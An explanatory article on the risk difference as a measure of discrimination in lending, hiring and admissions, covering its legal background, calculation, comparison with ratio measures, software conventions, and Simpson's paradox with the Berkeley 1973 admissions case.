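# Risk difference as a measure of disparate treatment: definition, conditioning on subpopulations, and reverse discrimination

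## Decisions, groups and two kinds of discrimination

The risk difference is the share of applicants in one group who get what they applied for, minus the share in the other group who do. Statisticians, lawyers and computer scientists use it to look for discrimination in lending, hiring, university admission and similar decisions, both in records of people's decisions and in the output of computer models. If a bank lends to 60% of the men who apply and 45% of the women, the risk difference is 15 percentage points. It is much harder to tell whether that gap is evidence that the bank treats women worse because they are women, and a good part of the literature on the measure addresses this question.

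Zhang, Wu and Wu (2016), in *Achieving Non-Discrimination in Data Release*, use the example of an invented university that records each applicant's gender, chosen major, test score (low or high) and admission decision. A thousand women and a thousand men apply. Overall, the university admits 370 women (37%) and 470 men (47%), a gap of ten percentage points (the paper's text gives 46% for men, but its table adds up to 470). But within each major, it admits women and men at the same rate, 32% in computer science and 52% in electrical engineering. Three quarters of the women applied to computer science, and three quarters of the men applied to electrical engineering.

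### Positive decisions and protected groups

Admission is the positive decision in this example because it is the outcome applicants want, whether or not the university was right to admit them. Žliobaitė (2015) points out in *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* that discrimination can occur only where one outcome is better than another, as a loan is better than no loan and an interest rate of 3% is better than one of 5%. If neither outcome is better, nobody is worse off for getting one rather than the other.

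In the example, women are the protected group and men the unprotected group. The law specifies which groups are protected. US federal statutes list categories such as race, sex, religion and disability, but the lists vary by sector. The statute on credit covers people who receive public assistance, while the one on employment does not. Romei and Ruggieri (2013), in *A multidisciplinary survey on discrimination analysis*, use "protected group" more loosely, for any group whose treatment an analyst is examining, whether or not a law protects it. This is the usual sense in work on measurement, where the choice of group is largely up to the analyst.

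The risk difference needs exactly two groups, and most populations have more. In *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, Kamiran and Calders (2011) single out one group and merge everybody else into the other. If the group of interest is Black applicants, the comparison group contains white applicants and every other minority. If those minorities also do badly, they lower the comparison group's rate, and the gap looks smaller than the one between Black and white applicants. A group can also be too broad. In *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*, Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini describe a lender whose records show no gap between women and men overall, although older women find it extremely hard to get a car loan. They therefore let the analyst define groups by several characteristics at once.

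### Decisions on record and decisions by a model

Kamiran and Calders define discrimination both for a set of recorded decisions and for a classifier, which is a program that learns from past cases how to sort new ones. In their example of ten job applicants, four of the five men and two of the five women got the job, a gap of 40 percentage points. To measure a classifier, the analyst runs it on a set of applicants and computes the same gap from its predictions instead of the employers' actual decisions. The two gaps can differ, but they are related because a classifier learns from the records. If an employment bureau's files show companies favouring white men for board positions, a model that fits those files well will favour them too.

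Sometimes the recorded outcome is not a decision. *Conscientious Classification* (d'Alessandro, O'Neil and LaGatta, 2019) describes a hiring model that learns from whether past applicants received an offer and then stayed at least two years. The employer decided whether to make the offer, but staying was partly up to the employee. The Adult dataset, a collection of US census records that researchers in this field use constantly, strictly speaking contains no decisions. *A Study of Top-K Measures for Discrimination Discovery* (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, 2012) points out that its 48,842 records concern only whether people's incomes are high or low. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless treat income in that dataset as the decision. An income gap between women and men in the dataset may be real and large, but it results from the actions of thousands of employers and of the workers themselves,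 so it cannot show that any particular decision-maker discriminated.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of their group membership, as when a university marks down applications from women. Disparate impact is the unequal effect of a rule that does not mention the group, such as a physics requirement for university admission in a country where few girls take physics at school. *What are disparate impact and disparate treatment?*, a guide from the human-resources association SHRM, illustrates the difference with hiring tests. Testing only certain minority applicants is disparate treatment, while a test given to everyone has a disparate impact if it unintentionally screens out far more minority applicants.

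The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights recounts in *The Origins of Disparate Impact and How it Works* that the civil rights laws of the 1960s made it unlawful to "discriminate" without specifying whether that meant only explicit differential treatment or also neutral procedures with unequal effects. Federal agencies read the laws as covering both.

European Union law has a similar pair of concepts, direct and indirect discrimination. Under the Racial Equality Directive of 2000, direct discrimination means treating someone worse, because of racial or ethnic origin, than another person is, has been or would be treated in a comparable situation. In *Non-discrimination law in Europe*, Zuiderveen Borgesius, Baranowska and colleagues (2024) call this "comparable to" disparate treatment. Žliobaitė's example of indirect discrimination is a club that accepts only a driving licence as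 identification, which excludes people with impaired sight. An organisation can be liable for indirect discrimination even if it, or its AI system, discriminated by accident.

Neither prohibition is absolute. A film company may reject women for a male role, and a haulage firm may require a truck-driving licence although fewer women than men hold one. It is also not always obvious which kind of discrimination a practice involves. Redlining, the refusal of loans to whole neighbourhoods, is a standard example of disparate impact because the bank decides by address rather than race. But in a segregated city an address is a proxy attribute, meaning that it stands in for group membership, and a bank that excluded postcodes for their racial make-up would be using addresses to decide by race. Romei and Ruggieri say that one purpose of the law on indirect discrimination is to prevent such evasions.

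Accounts differ on whether disparate treatment requires intent, which affects what a statistic could show about it. Romei and Ruggieri describe direct discrimination as intentional and say that the complainant has to prove the intent, for instance with a restaurant's sign refusing to serve Roma. The Leadership Conference, in *When Machines Discriminate* (2026), writes more cautiously that disparate treatment usually involves intent. It concludes that laws against disparate treatment do little about AI systems, because most were not designed to discriminate and many are too opaque for outsiders to discover when they treat people differently. D'Alessandro and colleagues rely on the wording of Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids refusing to hire someone "because of" race, sex and the other listed traits. They read this as a causal test of whether the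 decision would change if only the person's race changed. Motive is irrelevant to this test, and the directive's definition doesn't mention intention either. The risk difference could bear on disparate treatment only in this causal sense, because admission rates can't show what an admissions officer intended.

### "Reverse discrimination"

In work on the risk difference, reverse discrimination means discrimination against the group that the analyst has not labelled as protected. An example is a university that favours women over equally qualified men when women are the protected group. Zhang and colleagues, following earlier work by Žliobaitė and co-authors, warn that removing the whole of a raw gap can produce reverse discrimination. In their invented university, if the same people applied to the same majors and each major kept admitting the same share of its applicants, the ten-point gap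 could close only if at least some women had better odds than men with the same major and score. To count reverse discrimination as well, Zhang and colleagues use the absolute value of the gap, which registers a disadvantage for either group.

Outside this literature, the phrase "reverse discrimination" has a more contentious history. Romei and Ruggieri define it as the disadvantage that people outside the protected groups suffer from affirmative action, meaning policies such as hiring goals or admission preferences for groups that have faced discrimination. They note that some people equate reverse discrimination with affirmative action itself. One can object that this condemns a remedy by naming it after the wrong it is meant to repair. The word "reverse" also wrongly suggests that the two kinds of discrimination have similar histories. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in their textbook chapter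 *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law*, tie the protected categories to particular records of exclusion. In Louisiana, for example, they report that fewer than 1% of African Americans were registered to vote until the mid-1940s. They conclude that the list of protected traits "is not arbitrary and is deeply informed by history". A disadvantage of a few points for men in one department does not follow a comparable history of exclusion.

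The term "reverse discrimination" also draws an objection from the other side. Title VII names traits such as race and sex, not the groups that have suffered because of them. Under its wording, an employer who rejects a man because he is a man has discriminated because of sex, so the objection is that "reverse" is the wrong word. As a technical label, the term implies neither view. It describes the direction of a gap under a chosen labeling of the groups, and the gap may come from deliberate policy, prejudice or chance.

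### From epidemiology to data mining

The term "risk difference" comes from medicine, where epidemiologists use it for the difference between the proportions of people who fall ill in two groups, such as smokers and non-smokers. Romei and Ruggieri trace most of the measures in discrimination analysis to such studies. Some papers still treat risk as the chance of a bad outcome, in this case refusal, and define the risk difference as the protected group's refusal rate minus the unprotected group's. The result is the same. At the invented university, 63% of women and 53% of men are refused, which again gives a difference of ten percentage points.

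The risk difference was borrowed for statistical evidence on discrimination because it fitted the existing principle that a group's under-representation among those who obtain a benefit is a sign of possible discrimination. Legal systems measure under-representation in different ways. According to Pedreschi and colleagues, UK legislation mentions the risk difference, the EU's Court of Justice has put more weight on a ratio of refusal rates, and American courts mainly look at a ratio of success rates.

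Computer scientists took up the subject in 2008, starting with ratios. In *Discrimination-aware data mining*, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008) searched records of past decisions for discriminatory rules and showed that deleting sensitive attributes from the data does not guarantee fair treatment when other knowledge can stand in for them. In the longer version of that work, Ruggieri and colleagues illustrate the measurement with two rules about credit in New York City. In their example, 25% of people in the city receive a bad credit rating, compared with 75% of Black people there, so adding race to the rule triples the rate. In *Measuring Discrimination in Socially-Sensitive Decision Records*, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2009) defined their measures on the ordinary table of group against outcome and added tests of statistical significance. By 2012 they listed the risk difference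 among the "legally-grounded" measures for ranking suspicious patterns.

A related line of research focused more on keeping discrimination out of models than on finding it. In *Three naive Bayes approaches for discrimination-free classification* (2010), which won a Test of Time Award in 2020, Toon Calders and Sicco Verwer altered a simple probabilistic classifier so that its predictions would be independent of a sensitive attribute such as gender, even when it learned from data produced by biased decisions. Kamiran and Calders, working in the same line, adopted the plain difference in positive rates as their measure because the standard tests for comparing two proportions are built on it, though they conceded that one could argue similarly for a ratio.

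A risk difference computed over the whole population does not account for the possibility that the groups applied for different things or had different qualifications. Žliobaitė and co-authors proposed dividing the population by one attribute, such as the major applied for, and removing only the gaps that remained within each part. Zhang and colleagues thought this was the right direction but incomplete, because it gave no way to test which divisions were appropriate and did not allow for more than one appropriate division. Their 2016 method uses a causal graph to choose the subpopulations, then computes the risk difference within each and compares its absolute value with a threshold.

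### A gap and its cause

Specialists disagree about which kind of discrimination a risk difference detects. Žliobaitė's survey classifies it as a measure of indirect discrimination, whether or not the population is divided into subpopulations. Zhang and colleagues use it to find direct discrimination. The two views are closer than they seem. A gap over the whole population combines the effects of everything that produced it, including neutral rules and the applicants' own choices, so it resembles disparate impact. Comparing people with similar relevant characteristics removes those effects one at a time. If the people compared were alike in everything relevant except group membership, the remaining gap would be the effect of membership itself, which is disparate treatment in the causal sense.

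D'Alessandro and colleagues distinguish the gap among people who share the same observed characteristics from the gap among people who share the same unobserved ones as well. Only the second shows that group membership changed the decision. The two gaps are equal for a model whose inputs the auditor knows completely, since nothing unobserved can influence the output. They may differ for human decisions, because the records may omit something that influenced the decision. For example, an admissions committee may have read personal essays that aren't in the data. If the essays of women and men differed in quality, a gap could remain among applicants with the same major and test score even if the committee gave no weight to gender.

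## Computing the risk difference, and how it differs from a ratio

Every risk difference, for a whole population or one subpopulation, comes from four counts: the people in each of two groups who got the positive decision and those who did not. Suppose a lender accepts 60 of 200 applicants from the protected group and 150 of 300 from the unprotected group.

| | Accepted | Refused | Total | Acceptance rate |
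|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected group | 60 | 140 | 200 | 30% |
| Unprotected group | 150 | 150 | 300 | 50% |
| Everyone | 210 | 290 | 500 | 42% |

The risk difference (RD) is the unprotected group's acceptance rate minus the protected group's:

RD = p(y+ | s0) − p(y+ | s1) = 150/300 − 60/200 = 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20

Here y+ stands for a positive decision, s0 for the unprotected group and s1 for the protected group, so p(y+ | s0) is the share of the unprotected group that got a positive decision. An RD of 0.20 means the lender accepted 20 fewer applicants per hundred in the protected group than in the unprotected group. If the lender had accepted protected applicants at the unprotected group's rate, 40 more of the 200 protected applicants would have got a loan. The RD ranges from 1, when the lender accepts every unprotected applicant and no protected one, to −1 in the opposite case.

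### Ratios from the same table

The selection ratio divides the acceptance rates instead of subtracting them. Here it is 0.30/0.50 = 0.60, so a protected applicant has three fifths of an unprotected applicant's chance of a loan. The American four-fifths rule uses this ratio and treats a value below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. The risk ratio divides the refusal rates, which gives 0.70/0.50 = 1.40.

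The odds ratio compares the two groups' odds of refusal, meaning the number of people refused for each person accepted. The odds are 140/60 = 2.33 for protected applicants and 150/150 = 1 for unprotected ones, so the odds ratio is 2.33. It equals the risk ratio divided by the selection ratio. Žliobaitė attributes its popularity in the social and biomedical sciences to its convenient link with logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes. But the odds ratio is easy to misread. Protected applicants in the example are 1.4 times as likely to be refused, not 2.33 times. Romei and Ruggieri note that the odds ratio is close to the risk ratio only when refusals are rare. At refusal rates of 2% and 1%, the risk ratio is 2 and the odds ratio is 2.02.

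All these measures show the same direction of disparity. Pedreschi and colleagues point out that whenever the RD is above 0, the selection ratio is below 1 and the risk ratio and odds ratio are above 1. But the measures can rank two gaps differently by size, and the dispute between differences and ratios is about this ranking.

### Signs and names

Authors differ on which outcome to count and which group's rate to subtract, and changing either one reverses the sign of the difference. The version that Romei and Ruggieri use counts refusals and also reverses the order of subtraction, so the sign stays the same. *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance* (Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues, 2024) reverses only the order of subtraction, so its figure for the lender would be −0.20.

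The coding of outcomes causes more trouble when a model predicts something bad. *Access Denied* (2025), a paper on audits of algorithms, gives the example of a model that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. If the analyst has coded "will not reoffend" as the positive decision, a negative difference means that the model labels Black defendants as future reoffenders more often, which may lead to them being denied parole. If the data use 1 for "will reoffend" and the software treats 1 as positive, the same negative number means that the model labels Black defendants as reoffenders less often. Anyone reporting a difference therefore needs to state the outcome counted and the order of subtraction, or describe the result in words. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), an audit of hiring software, always describes a gap as bias against the group with the worse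 outcome rather than bias towards the other group.

The measure also has many names. Žliobaitė calls it the mean difference, because a group's acceptance rate is the average of its outcomes when each acceptance is coded as 1 and each refusal as 0. The same formula works for numerical outcomes such as interest rates, where it gives the difference between the two groups' averages. Calders and Verwer called it the discrimination score, and in medicine it is also called the absolute risk reduction. Software packages mostly use "statistical parity difference" or "demographic parity difference".

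Some of these names have more than one meaning. Yang, Huang and Chang (2025), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features*, use "mean difference" for the gap between a group and the whole population, which gives a different number from the risk difference. "Disparate impact" has at least three meanings. In law it is a kind of discrimination, and in IBM's software it is the selection ratio. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, the guide to a widely used toolkit, lists it as another name for demographic parity, the condition that all groups have equal rates.

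### What software returns

AIF360, a fairness toolkit from IBM, subtracts the privileged group's rate of positive outcomes from the unprivileged group's. The label 1 counts as positive unless the user chooses another. The function measures the gap in the recorded outcomes, but if the user also supplies a model's predictions, it measures the gap in those instead.

IBM's *Watson OpenScale fairness metrics* gives the same formula, calling the protected group "monitored" and the unprotected group "reference". But it wrongly says that a value under 0 means a higher benefit for the monitored group. The example lender scores −0.20 under this formula because the monitored group got fewer loans, so a user who relied on IBM's explanation would conclude that the lender favoured protected applicants. IBM's *Statistical parity difference evaluation metric* (2025) describes the metric for a newer product,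 which also applies it to prompt templates, the reusable instructions that make a language model classify text.

Fairlearn subtracts the lowest group rate from the highest, so its result is never negative. The *DemographicParityDifference* function in PyTorch's Ignite library does the same. With two groups, this is the absolute value of the RD, so the user has to look at the two rates to see which group did worse.

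| Source | Calculation | Result for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Romei and Ruggieri | protected refusal rate − unprotected refusal rate | 0.20 |
| Brzezinski and colleagues | protected acceptance rate − unprotected acceptance rate | −0.20 |
| AIF360 and IBM | protected acceptance rate − unprotected acceptance rate | −0.20 |
| Fairlearn and PyTorch | highest acceptance rate − lowest acceptance rate | 0.20 |

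### Comparison with the overall rate

Some analysts compare the protected group with everyone instead of with the unprotected group. Romei and Ruggieri call the result the extended difference. For the lender, it is the overall acceptance rate minus the protected group's rate, or 0.42 − 0.30 = 0.12.

The extended difference is smaller than the RD because the overall rate includes the protected group itself. The exact relation is

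overall rate − protected group's rate = p(s0) × RD

where p(s0) is the unprotected group's share of all applicants, here 0.60, and 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12. The larger the protected group, the more the comparison shrinks. If 90% of applicants were protected, the same acceptance rates of 30% and 50% would give an extended difference of only 0.02. The size of the groups says nothing about how the lender treats either of them, so the RD is the better measure of a gap between two groups.

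### More than two groups

With several groups, the overall rate is more useful because it gives every group the same comparator. Žliobaitė describes three ways to split the problem into two-way comparisons. One can compare every pair of groups, each group with everyone else, or each group with one reference group. For five groups, these take ten, five and four comparisons respectively.

The analyst then has to combine the results. Žliobaitė recommends reporting the largest gap, citing conversations with legal experts, and mentions a sum weighted by group size as an alternative. A weighted sum can hide severe treatment of a small group. Reporting the largest gap avoids this, but when there are many small groups, some gap will be large by chance alone.

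Fairlearn's guide has an example with 18 people in groups of four, six and eight. The model selects 75% of the group of four and 50% of each of the others, so the function returns 0.25, the gap between the highest and lowest rates. A second setting compares each group's rate with the overall rate, here 56%, and returns the largest absolute gap, 0.19. Neither result shows which groups produced the gap, and the group under investigation may not be one of them. If the model had selected 60% of a protected group and 75% and 50% of two others, the first setting would still return 0.25, although the protected group's rate was only 15 percentage points below the highest.

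Yang and colleagues compare the rate for each combination of characteristics with the overall rate. Four racial categories and two genders make eight groups, and the measure is the largest gap between any group's rate and the overall rate, in either direction. They also divide each group's rate by the overall rate and take the smallest ratio. This ratio would not detect a group with an unusually high acceptance rate, so they repeat the calculation for refusals, where the same group has an unusually low rate.

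### The largest possible gap

The lender's RD could not have been 1, because it accepted only 210 people and had 300 unprotected applicants. Even if it had ranked every unprotected applicant ahead of every protected one, the acceptance rates would have been 210/300 = 0.70 for unprotected applicants and 0 for protected applicants, giving an RD of 0.70.

Žliobaitė (2015), in *On the relation between accuracy and fairness in binary classification*, proposed dividing the RD by this limit. She called the result the normalised difference. In general the limit is

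d_max = min( p(y+)/p(s0), p(y−)/p(s1) )

where p(y+) and p(y−) are the overall shares of positive and negative decisions, and p(s0) and p(s1) the shares of unprotected and protected people. If there are too few acceptances for the whole unprotected group, that group takes them all and its acceptance rate is p(y+)/p(s0), against 0 for the protected group. If there are enough, every unprotected applicant gets in and all the refusals fall on the protected group. The gap then equals the protected group's refusal rate, p(y−)/p(s1). Whichever expression does not apply comes out at 1 or more, so taking the smaller one always picks the right case. Žliobaitė likens this extreme to a "supposedly fictional" evacuation of the Titanic in which all the first-class passengers go before anyone from third class.

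For the lender, the limit is 0.70 and the normalised difference is 0.20/0.70 = 0.29. If 90% of people are protected and 90% of decisions are positive, the limit is only 0.10/0.90 = 0.11. An RD of 0.11 is then the worst possible and gives a normalised difference of 1.

In that case, 89% of protected applicants would get loans, against 100% of the others. The RD describes that difference in chances correctly, but it leaves out that every refusal went to a protected applicant. Žliobaitė considers the RD misleading here because a value close to zero conceals nearly maximal discrimination. The normalised difference instead measures how close the lender came to giving one group complete priority, which is arguably more relevant if the aim is to detect how the lender ranks people.

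The distinction matters when one compares models that accept different numbers of people. Žliobaitė trained three common classifiers on the Adult census data, where the "positive decision" is a high income and the protected group is women. In the data, 24.7% of people had high incomes, the RD was 19.9 points and the normalised difference was 54.4%. A logistic regression with gender among its inputs predicted a high income for only 20.2%. Its RD was lower, at 18.3 points, but its normalised difference was higher, at 61.4%. The other two classifiers showed the same pattern. The RD fell mostly because the models made fewer positive predictions, so it would be misleading to conclude from the RD alone that they had slightly reduced the gap. She also varied the score that one model required for a positive prediction. The model's ranking of people stayed the same, but the RD shrank towards zero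 as the model accepted nearly everyone or nearly no one.

The normalised difference can fall below −1 when the gap favours the protected group, because its limit assumes that unprotected people are accepted first. If the example lender accepted all 200 protected applicants and then 10 unprotected ones, the RD would be 0.03 − 1 = −0.97, and dividing by 0.70 would give −1.38. Žliobaitė's survey lists −1 as the lower limit, which is correct only if the two groups are equal in size or if half of all decisions are positive. For a reverse gap, the appropriate limit is the smaller of p(y+)/p(s1) and p(y−)/p(s0), which is 0.97 for this lender.

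### Žliobaitė's experiments and her case against ratios

In her survey, Žliobaitė tested the measures on artificial data in which she controlled the amount of discrimination. For each setting she generated 10,000 people and randomly assigned each a score and a group. To introduce 50% discrimination, for example, she picked half of the people and reassigned their group labels so that the unprotected group had the highest scores among them. She then gave positive decisions to the highest scorers overall, computed each measure, and averaged the results over 100 runs. She repeated this for different proportions of protected people and of positive decisions.

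The normalised difference recovered the amount of discrimination she had put in, whatever the proportions. The plain RD rose and fell with the amount of discrimination but also depended heavily on the proportions. The selection ratio and the odds ratio were very sensitive to the proportions, and when positive decisions were rare, all the ratios indicated high discrimination even when there was almost none. She recommended the normalised difference in general and the plain RD when groups and outcomes are roughly balanced. She did not recommend any of the ratios.

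The success of the normalised difference is only limited evidence in its favour, because the experiment defines discrimination in the same way as the measure does. The gap is the largest possible, d_max, among the people whose labels she rearranged, and zero on average among everyone else. If she rearranges a fraction d of the labels, the whole gap is about d × d_max, and dividing by d_max gives d. The experiment confirms that the measure recovers this kind of priority, but it cannot show that priority is the right thing to measure.

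The result for ratios depends on the same definition. In her setting with 90% protected people and 10% positive decisions, rearranging a tenth of the population gives acceptance rates of about 19% for the unprotected group and 9% for the protected group. The RD is 0.10, which matches the 10% rearranged, while the selection ratio is 0.47. Žliobaitė thinks the ratio exaggerates a small amount of discrimination. But a protected applicant has less than half an unprotected applicant's chance of acceptance, and many people would not call that small.

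Her other objection is that ratios use unequal scales for discrimination and reverse discrimination. The RD goes from 1 through 0 to −1. The selection ratio goes from 0 through 1 to infinity, so all discrimination against the protected group falls between 0 and 1. If the lender's two groups swapped acceptance rates, the RD would change from 0.20 to −0.20, but the selection ratio would change from 0.60 to 1.67. If a bank had two branches, one with each pattern, their average RD would be zero, but their average ratio would be 1.13, as if the bank favoured the protected group. Taking logarithms of the ratios solves this problem, since the logarithms of 0.60 and 1.67 are −0.51 and 0.51, which cancel.

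Brzezinski and colleagues followed Žliobaitė in choosing differences and added the practical reason that differences are less prone to division by zero. The selection ratio is undefined if the lender accepts nobody from the unprotected group.

### Rankings on the German credit data

An investigator with thousands of subpopulations to examine and little time will start with the largest gaps, so the choice of measure determines which cases get examined. Pedreschi and colleagues tested how much this choice matters using the German credit dataset, a public set of 1,000 bank customers rated as good or bad credit risks. A program searched for combinations of a protected group, such as foreign workers or older people, and a context, such as applying for a loan to buy a new car. They ranked the combinations by each measure and compared the top 1,000 from each ranking.

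Ranking by RD missed a context with a risk ratio of 6.26, about three times the cut-off for the top 1,000 by risk ratio. Ranking by risk ratio missed a context with an RD of 0.36, when the cut-off for the RD list was 0.20. These cut-offs imply that refusal rates in the first context were at most about 24% for the protected group and 4% for the unprotected group, while in the second they were at least about 70% and 33%. It is hard to say that either context deserved less attention. In the first, protected applicants faced a risk of refusal that few others did, while the second had more extra refusals per hundred applicants.

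The RD list had most in common with the list by selection ratio. The smallest overlap was between the risk ratio and the selection ratio, which are both ratios but count opposite outcomes. These are the measures that EU and American courts respectively favour, so investigators on the two continents could start from the same records and pursue largely different cases. (The paper's conclusion accidentally swaps the two legal systems.)

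Changing the comparator also had a large effect. Ranking by the extended difference, which compares the protected group with everyone, missed the context with the highest RD, 0.59. Given the formula for the extended difference, unprotected people must have made up at most about 13% of that context.

### Low rates

The case for ratios is strongest when both rates are low. *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics* (Yeh, Metevier et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Its false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders it wrongly flags, is 0.02 for Black defendants and 0.01 for white defendants. Black defendants who would not reoffend are therefore twice as likely as white ones to be flagged, even though the difference of 0.01 looks negligible.

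Yeh and colleagues also asked five sets of authors who had trained fair models with one of the two approaches why they had chosen it. All five had used the difference simply because previous work had.

Their main mathematical result connects the two approaches. If one measures the ratio gap as 1 minus the smaller rate divided by the larger, then

ratio gap = difference / larger rate

The lender's ratio gap is 0.20/0.50 = 0.40, or 1 minus the selection ratio of 0.60. Since no rate exceeds 1, the ratio gap is never smaller than the difference. Keeping the ratio gap below 0.20 therefore also keeps the difference below 0.20, but limiting only the difference allows any ratio.

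How much the choice of measure matters depends on the range of the acceptance rates. If both rates lie between 40% and 70%, an RD of 0.10 corresponds to a ratio gap between 0.14 and 0.20, so the choice makes little difference. If the rates can be as low as 1%, the same RD can correspond to a ratio gap as high as 0.91.

Yeh and colleagues checked the relationship by generating 1.5 million random models on each of two datasets, one of American defendants and one of political statements labelled true or false. When they withheld race or party, and the attributes that stood in for it, differences in false positive rates stayed small without any effort to make the models fair, but the ratio gaps still ranged from 0 to 1. Almost any model may therefore satisfy a limit on the difference. These experiments used error rates and accuracy rather than acceptance rates, although the algebra applies to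 all of them. The paper recommends ratios unless there is a specific reason to prefer differences, such as a legal requirement.

Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, defends ratios on similar grounds. A gap of 0.01 is trivial between rates of 0.51 and 0.50 (a ratio of 1.02) but serious between 0.02 and 0.01 (a ratio of 2). Than also notes that a difference can shrink just because a system improves for everyone. If two groups' error rates fall from 20% and 10% to 4% and 1%, the difference drops from 0.10 to 0.03, but the ratio rises from 2 to 4.

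Than concedes that ratios mislead when both rates are close to zero, because negligible fluctuations can produce large ratios. The paper therefore sets a minimum value, or floor, for the denominator. With a floor of 0.05, rates of 0.02 and 0.01 give 0.02/0.05 = 0.4 instead of 2, and the measure no longer signals a problem. Choosing the floor requires a judgement about which rates are too small to matter, which is similar to the judgement that users of differences make when they ignore small gaps.

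Another problem with ratios is that they depend on which outcome one counts. Suppose a lender refuses 2% of protected applicants and 1% of unprotected ones. The risk ratio is 2, which suggests a large disparity. The selection ratio, which compares acceptances, is 0.98/0.99 ≈ 0.99, which suggests near equality and easily satisfies the four-fifths rule. The RD is 0.01 either way. Anyone who argues from a ratio has to justify counting refusals rather than acceptances, or the reverse.

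The normalised difference makes this choice automatically. When acceptances are scarcer than unprotected applicants, it reduces to a formula containing only the selection ratio r and the sizes of the groups:

normalised difference = p(s0)(1 − r) / (p(s0) + p(s1)r)

When there are fewer refusals than protected applicants, a similar formula holds with the ratio of refusal rates. For two groups of equal size, the normalised difference is 0.33 when the acceptance rates are 2% and 1%, and 0.01 when they are 51% and 50%, so it separates the two cases that Than wanted to distinguish. Žliobaitė recommended this measure in place of ratios, but it behaves much like a ratio when one outcome is rare.

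Yeh and colleagues advise anyone who uses the difference to report the ratio as well. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), an evaluation of methods for correcting models, gives the difference in positive rates for every case it covers and the ratio where available. Publishing the four counts is even better, because readers can then compute whichever measure they prefer and see whether a striking ratio rests on only a few decisions.

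## Choosing the subpopulations within which to compare

At the invented university of Zhang and colleagues, women's overall admission rate is ten percentage points below men's, although the rates within each major are equal. Here are the same 2,000 applicants sorted by major and test score:

| Major and test score | Women: applied | Women: admitted | Men: applied | Men: admitted | Rate for each gender |
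|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science, low | 450 | 90 | 150 | 30 | 20% |
| Computer science, high | 300 | 150 | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Electrical engineering, low | 150 | 60 | 450 | 180 | 40% |
| Electrical engineering, high | 100 | 70 | 300 | 210 | 70% |
| All | 1,000 | 370 | 1,000 | 470 | women 37%, men 47% |

The rates are equal at each test score too, so the gap comes entirely from how many men and women applied to each major. Most women applied to the more selective one.

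A conditional risk difference is the risk difference within one subpopulation:

RD(z) = p(y+ | s0, z) − p(y+ | s1, z)

Here z is the value of one or more attributes that everyone in the subpopulation shares. For computer science, RD(z) = 80/250 − 240/750 = 0.32 − 0.32 = 0, and it is also zero for electrical engineering.

Dividing the applicants by score alone does not remove the gap. Among those with low scores, the university admits 210 of 600 men (35%) and 150 of 600 women (25%). Among those with high scores, it admits 260 of 400 men (65%) and 220 of 400 women (55%). The gap at each score level is 10 percentage points, the same as the overall gap, because three quarters of the men at each level applied to the easier major and three quarters of the women to the harder one. It therefore does not show that the university holds women to a higher standard than men with the same score. Zhang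 and colleagues conclude that a lawsuit based on either the overall gap or the gaps by score would be groundless.

### Berkeley, 1973

The best-known real case of this kind is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. For autumn 1973 the university received 8,442 applications from men and 4,321 from women, and admitted about 44% of the men and 35% of the women. According to Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, an associate dean feared a lawsuit. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell looked for the departments responsible, but reported in a 1975 article that the departments' decisions did not account for the gap. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of either gender.

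*Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* (Freedman, Pisani and Purves, 1998) gives figures for the six largest departments, which received over a third of all applications. The last column is the men's admission rate minus the women's.

| Department | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted | RD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% | −0.20 |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% | −0.05 |
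| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% | 0.03 |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% | −0.02 |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% | 0.04 |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% | −0.01 |
| All six | 2,691 | 45% | 1,835 | 30% | 0.14 |

(The rounded rates for all six departments differ by 15 points, but the exact difference is 14.)

Just over half of the men but only 7% of the women applied to departments A and B, which admitted nearly two thirds of their applicants. To remove the effect of these choices, Freedman and colleagues averaged the departments' admission rates for each gender, weighting each department by its total number of applicants. The averages were 39% for men and 43% for women, so women now had the slightly higher rate.

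Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within the parts of a population can vanish or reverse in the population as a whole. The paradox can also hide discrimination. In *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders describe a university with two programmes that both favour men. Medicine admits 25% of men and 15% of women, and computer science admits 45% of men and 35% of women. If 800 of 1,000 women and 200 of 1,000 men apply to medicine, and the rest apply to computer science, the university admits 41% of men and 19% of women, a gap of 22 points. If instead 200 women and 800 men apply to medicine, it admits 29% of men and 31% of women. Women then seem to have a small advantage, although their admission rate is ten points lower than men's in both programmes.

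### Explained and unexplained differences

With two programmes, an analyst can simply report two conditional risk differences. With a hundred departments, a single figure is more convenient, and Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders proposed one in 2011. They divide the overall gap into a part that an accepted attribute explains and a remainder, which they call "bad discrimination". Žliobaitė's later survey uses the more neutral name "unexplained difference":

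explained difference = Σ p\*(y+ | z) × ( p(z | s0) − p(z | s1) )

unexplained difference = RD − explained difference

The sum runs over all values of z, such as all majors. The term in brackets is the share of the unprotected group that chose a major minus the share of the protected group that did. The term p\*(y+ | z) is the acceptance rate that applicants to that major should have faced, whatever their group. The explained difference is therefore the gap that would remain if the university ignored gender but women and men still applied to different majors.

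For the admissions table, p\* is 0.32 in computer science and 0.52 in electrical engineering. A quarter of men and three quarters of women chose computer science, and the reverse holds for electrical engineering:

explained difference = 0.32 × (0.25 − 0.75) + 0.52 × (0.75 − 0.25) = −0.16 + 0.26 = 0.10

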